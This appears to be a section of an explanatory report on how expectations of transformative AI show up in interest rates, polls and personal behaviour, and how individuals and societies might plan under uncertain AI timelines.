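The 10-year real rate was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, so it has gone up by more than a point since ChatGPT appeared. Growing belief in transformative AI is one possible reason, but AI companies can also push rates up by borrowing to build data centres, whether or not anybody holds that belief. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, against $108 billion in all of 2025, according to CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). Governments were also borrowing heavily, and investors expected central banks to raise rates.

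The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it had raised expectations of growth. They considered inflation and government deficits more important.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that AI did much to raise long-term yields and blames deficits instead. He notes that yields hardly moved in early November, when AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. This evidence covers only one week. It also tests whether borrowing to build data centres raises yields better than it tests whether expected growth from AI does, since stricter building permits might delay data centres without changing expectations of growth in the 2040s.

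### What happens when a new model comes out?

Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) offers a narrower test. It examines American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The Ramsey rule implies that yields should have risen if a release made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. Instead, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

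To check whether the fall was a coincidence, the two economists repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Falls this large were rare in the random sets. The overall result held up over a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, but not over 30 days once they allowed for having tested many kinds of bond. They also split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for general AI earlier or later. The falls were concentrated in the 17 cases where the date moved earlier, so they seem to be related to AI.

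The simplest reading is that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty releases would then have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. That is hard to believe unless other news reversed it. Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), further complicates this reading because it found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone could download.

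### Can anyone read the market this way?

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one typical saver, but AI might enrich some people while ruining others. Suppose shareholders expect to do well and office workers expect to lose their jobs. The workers will save more and want safe bonds, which pushes interest rates down even though output is growing faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with this kind of inequality, built by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

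An earlier model by the same economist gives nearly the opposite answer. In Maresca (2025), households expect AI to replace labour and expect its earnings to go to whoever is already wealthy, so they race to build up wealth beforehand. Capital gives them a claim on those earnings but bonds don't, so bonds have to pay more to attract buyers. One-year rates reach 10 to 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this race. The sign of the effect therefore depends on who expects to gain, which economists can't infer from interest rates alone.

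Chow and colleagues list other exceptions. People who become less sure of their future incomes save more as a precaution, which can outweigh the effect of higher average growth. New inventions might give people so many new things to want that extra money stays just as valuable to them when they are rich. The same would be true if people cared only about having more than their neighbours. The risk of extinction should raise rates even in these cases.

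In their original forum post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offered two explanations for low interest rates: transformative AI was probably decades away, or investors were badly wrong. Maresca's work adds the possibility that investors expect it and rates are low anyway. Low rates are still decent evidence against a widely shared expectation of imminent extinction or of riches for everyone, but they are poor evidence against a transition that most savers fear would lower their wages.

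### What does the public expect?

Pollsters rarely ask what people expect within their own lifetimes, but some ask about a fixed number of years. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Sixty-four per cent expected fewer jobs, compared with 39 per cent of the 1,013 AI experts Pew also surveyed. Seventeen per cent of the public thought AI's effect on the country over that period would be positive, compared with 56 per cent of the experts. About 85 per cent of people alive today will still be alive in 2044, so most respondents were describing a future they will probably see.

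In 2023, the market-research company Ipsos asked 22,816 adults in 31 countries whether they agreed that products and services using AI would "profoundly change my daily life in the next 3–5 years". Two-thirds agreed. A person could agree because they expected a better phone, so the result is weak evidence that people expect a second industrial revolution.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by various dates. The median answer was a 54 per cent chance by 2028. The public expected such machines much sooner than most researchers did at the time. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts'. People seem to give early dates for a sweeping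 description and late ones for a specific task, which suggests that many are guessing.

### Do such beliefs change what people do?

Evidence that beliefs about AI change behaviour is mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to still be here. Alice Blair told *Forbes* the same year that she had left MIT because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. Both have thought about AI far more than most of the people Pew surveyed.

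Research on ordinary mortality gives firmer evidence that people plan around how long they expect to live. Chow and colleagues review several examples:

- In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives, and people responded by saving more and spending more on education.
- Also in Malawi, researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy what it really was. They then invested more in crops and livestock, although nothing had changed except their beliefs.
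- People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- During the 1980s, countries where people thought nuclear war more likely tended to have lower savings rates. This comparison covered only 19 rich countries, and many other things could explain it.

A genetic test is much more certain than an AI forecast, though, and these studies are about dying early. They can't show how people would react to a good chance of becoming rich.

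### Advice for one life

Writers who expect an early transition disagree about what to do with money. Soares's choice follows the logic of the Ramsey rule. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised his readers in 2025 to save more, because AI might push down their wages while making capital more valuable. His advice is also safer if he is wrong about the date, because someone who saves too much can retire early. A 30-year-old who stops saving $5,000 a year for a decade will have about $160,000 less at 65, if savings earn 4 per cent a year after inflation. If the transition began in 2060, she would be 64 and might need that money to get through the disruption.

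Todd recommends learning skills that AI can't easily match, that companies need to use AI, that produce something people want much more of, and that others find hard to learn. Managing a team that uses AI is one example. This advice is sensible for almost any transition date, and would have been useful to a factory engineer in 1905, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows which skills AI will lack in five years. Moving into AI safety is riskier. The work would still matter if the transition came in 2060, but someone who took the job only because it was urgent might regret giving up a profession they preferred.

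The decision to leave university depends more than any other on when the transition comes. If AI replaces most graduates by 2030, a student who starts in 2026 gets little from the degree except the experience, but if the transition comes in 2060 or never, she could use the degree for thirty years or more. A leave of absence gives up much less than dropping out, and suits somebody with a job offer that can't wait. Training for a profession that takes many years to enter, such as surgery, is a larger gamble of the same kind.

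In their 2004 book, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman advise readers to stay alive until medicine can stop ageing. Exercise and not smoking are worthwhile whatever happens with AI, and they matter more if the transition is late, because more people will die before it happens. Kurzweil also takes dozens of supplements a day, which are a waste of money on any timeline if they do nothing.

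Decisions about having children are harder to hedge because they can't be made in part. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Mowshowitz tells people who want children to have them, and warns against running up debts that would be ruinous if life carried on as normal. A couple who decide at 30 to postpone children until the future looks clearer could reach 40 still unsure about AI and find that they can no longer conceive. If the transition then came in 2060, they would have missed decades of family life, and a child born in 2027 would have been 33. Some people may reasonably decide that a high risk of catastrophe makes it wrong to have a child, but that depends on how likely they think catastrophe is as well as when it might come.

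### Preparing as a society

Governments and charities face the same uncertainty about when the transition will come, but they can divide the work among many people. Karnofsky ended his series on the most important century with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, because he wasn't sure which actions would help and thought some well-meant ones could do harm. He asked readers to do things that are clearly good now and otherwise to get into a position to act later. A civil servant could, for example, learn enough about AI to take a related post when one opens, and would lose little if the transition came late or never. But the advice doesn't specify when to stop preparing and act, so people may stay vigilant indefinitely.

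MacAskill and Moorhouse want some decisions made before more capable AI can help with them. If AI packs a century of progress into a decade, they argue, people could leave many of the resulting problems to later AI systems, which would be better at solving them. For other problems, the opportunity to act will have passed by then. One example is deciding who may claim resources in space. Today no country knows whether it would win a race for them, so all have some reason to agree to share. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to share.

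An agreement like this would still be useful if AI developed slowly, because countries may compete over space anyway. But rules written early can be bad, since governments in 2026 know little about what people will want from space in 2060. A treaty that is hard to change could cause the kind of permanent mistake that MacAskill and Moorhouse want to avoid. A treaty that expires after twenty years unless its members renew it would reduce that danger.

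Because the date of the transition is uncertain, Ord recommends dividing effort between early and late dates. Some people should work on things that would help almost immediately, such as emergency plans for a dangerous model. Others should take on slow projects, such as founding a field of research and training its first students, even though an early transition would make much of that work useless.

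How to split the effort depends on whose forecast one uses. Suppose a research programme that starts now needs ten years to produce anything. If the probabilities are spread evenly within each period, as in the estimates of how many people would see the transition, the programme has about a 45 per cent chance of finishing before AGI arrives under Alexander's forecast, and more than 80 per cent under that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. To justify funding it, someone who accepts Alexander's dates would need the programme to be roughly twice as valuable, if it finishes in time, as someone who accepts the panel's would.

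Which dates to plan for depends on how much good the work would do, as well as how likely each date is. Few people may be ready for an early transition, so each extra person working on it could make a large difference. But a late transition leaves time for students to become professors and for small organisations to grow. MacAskill and Taylor argue in their 2026 article that work aimed at early dates doesn't obviously do more good, so it shouldn't automatically get most of the money.
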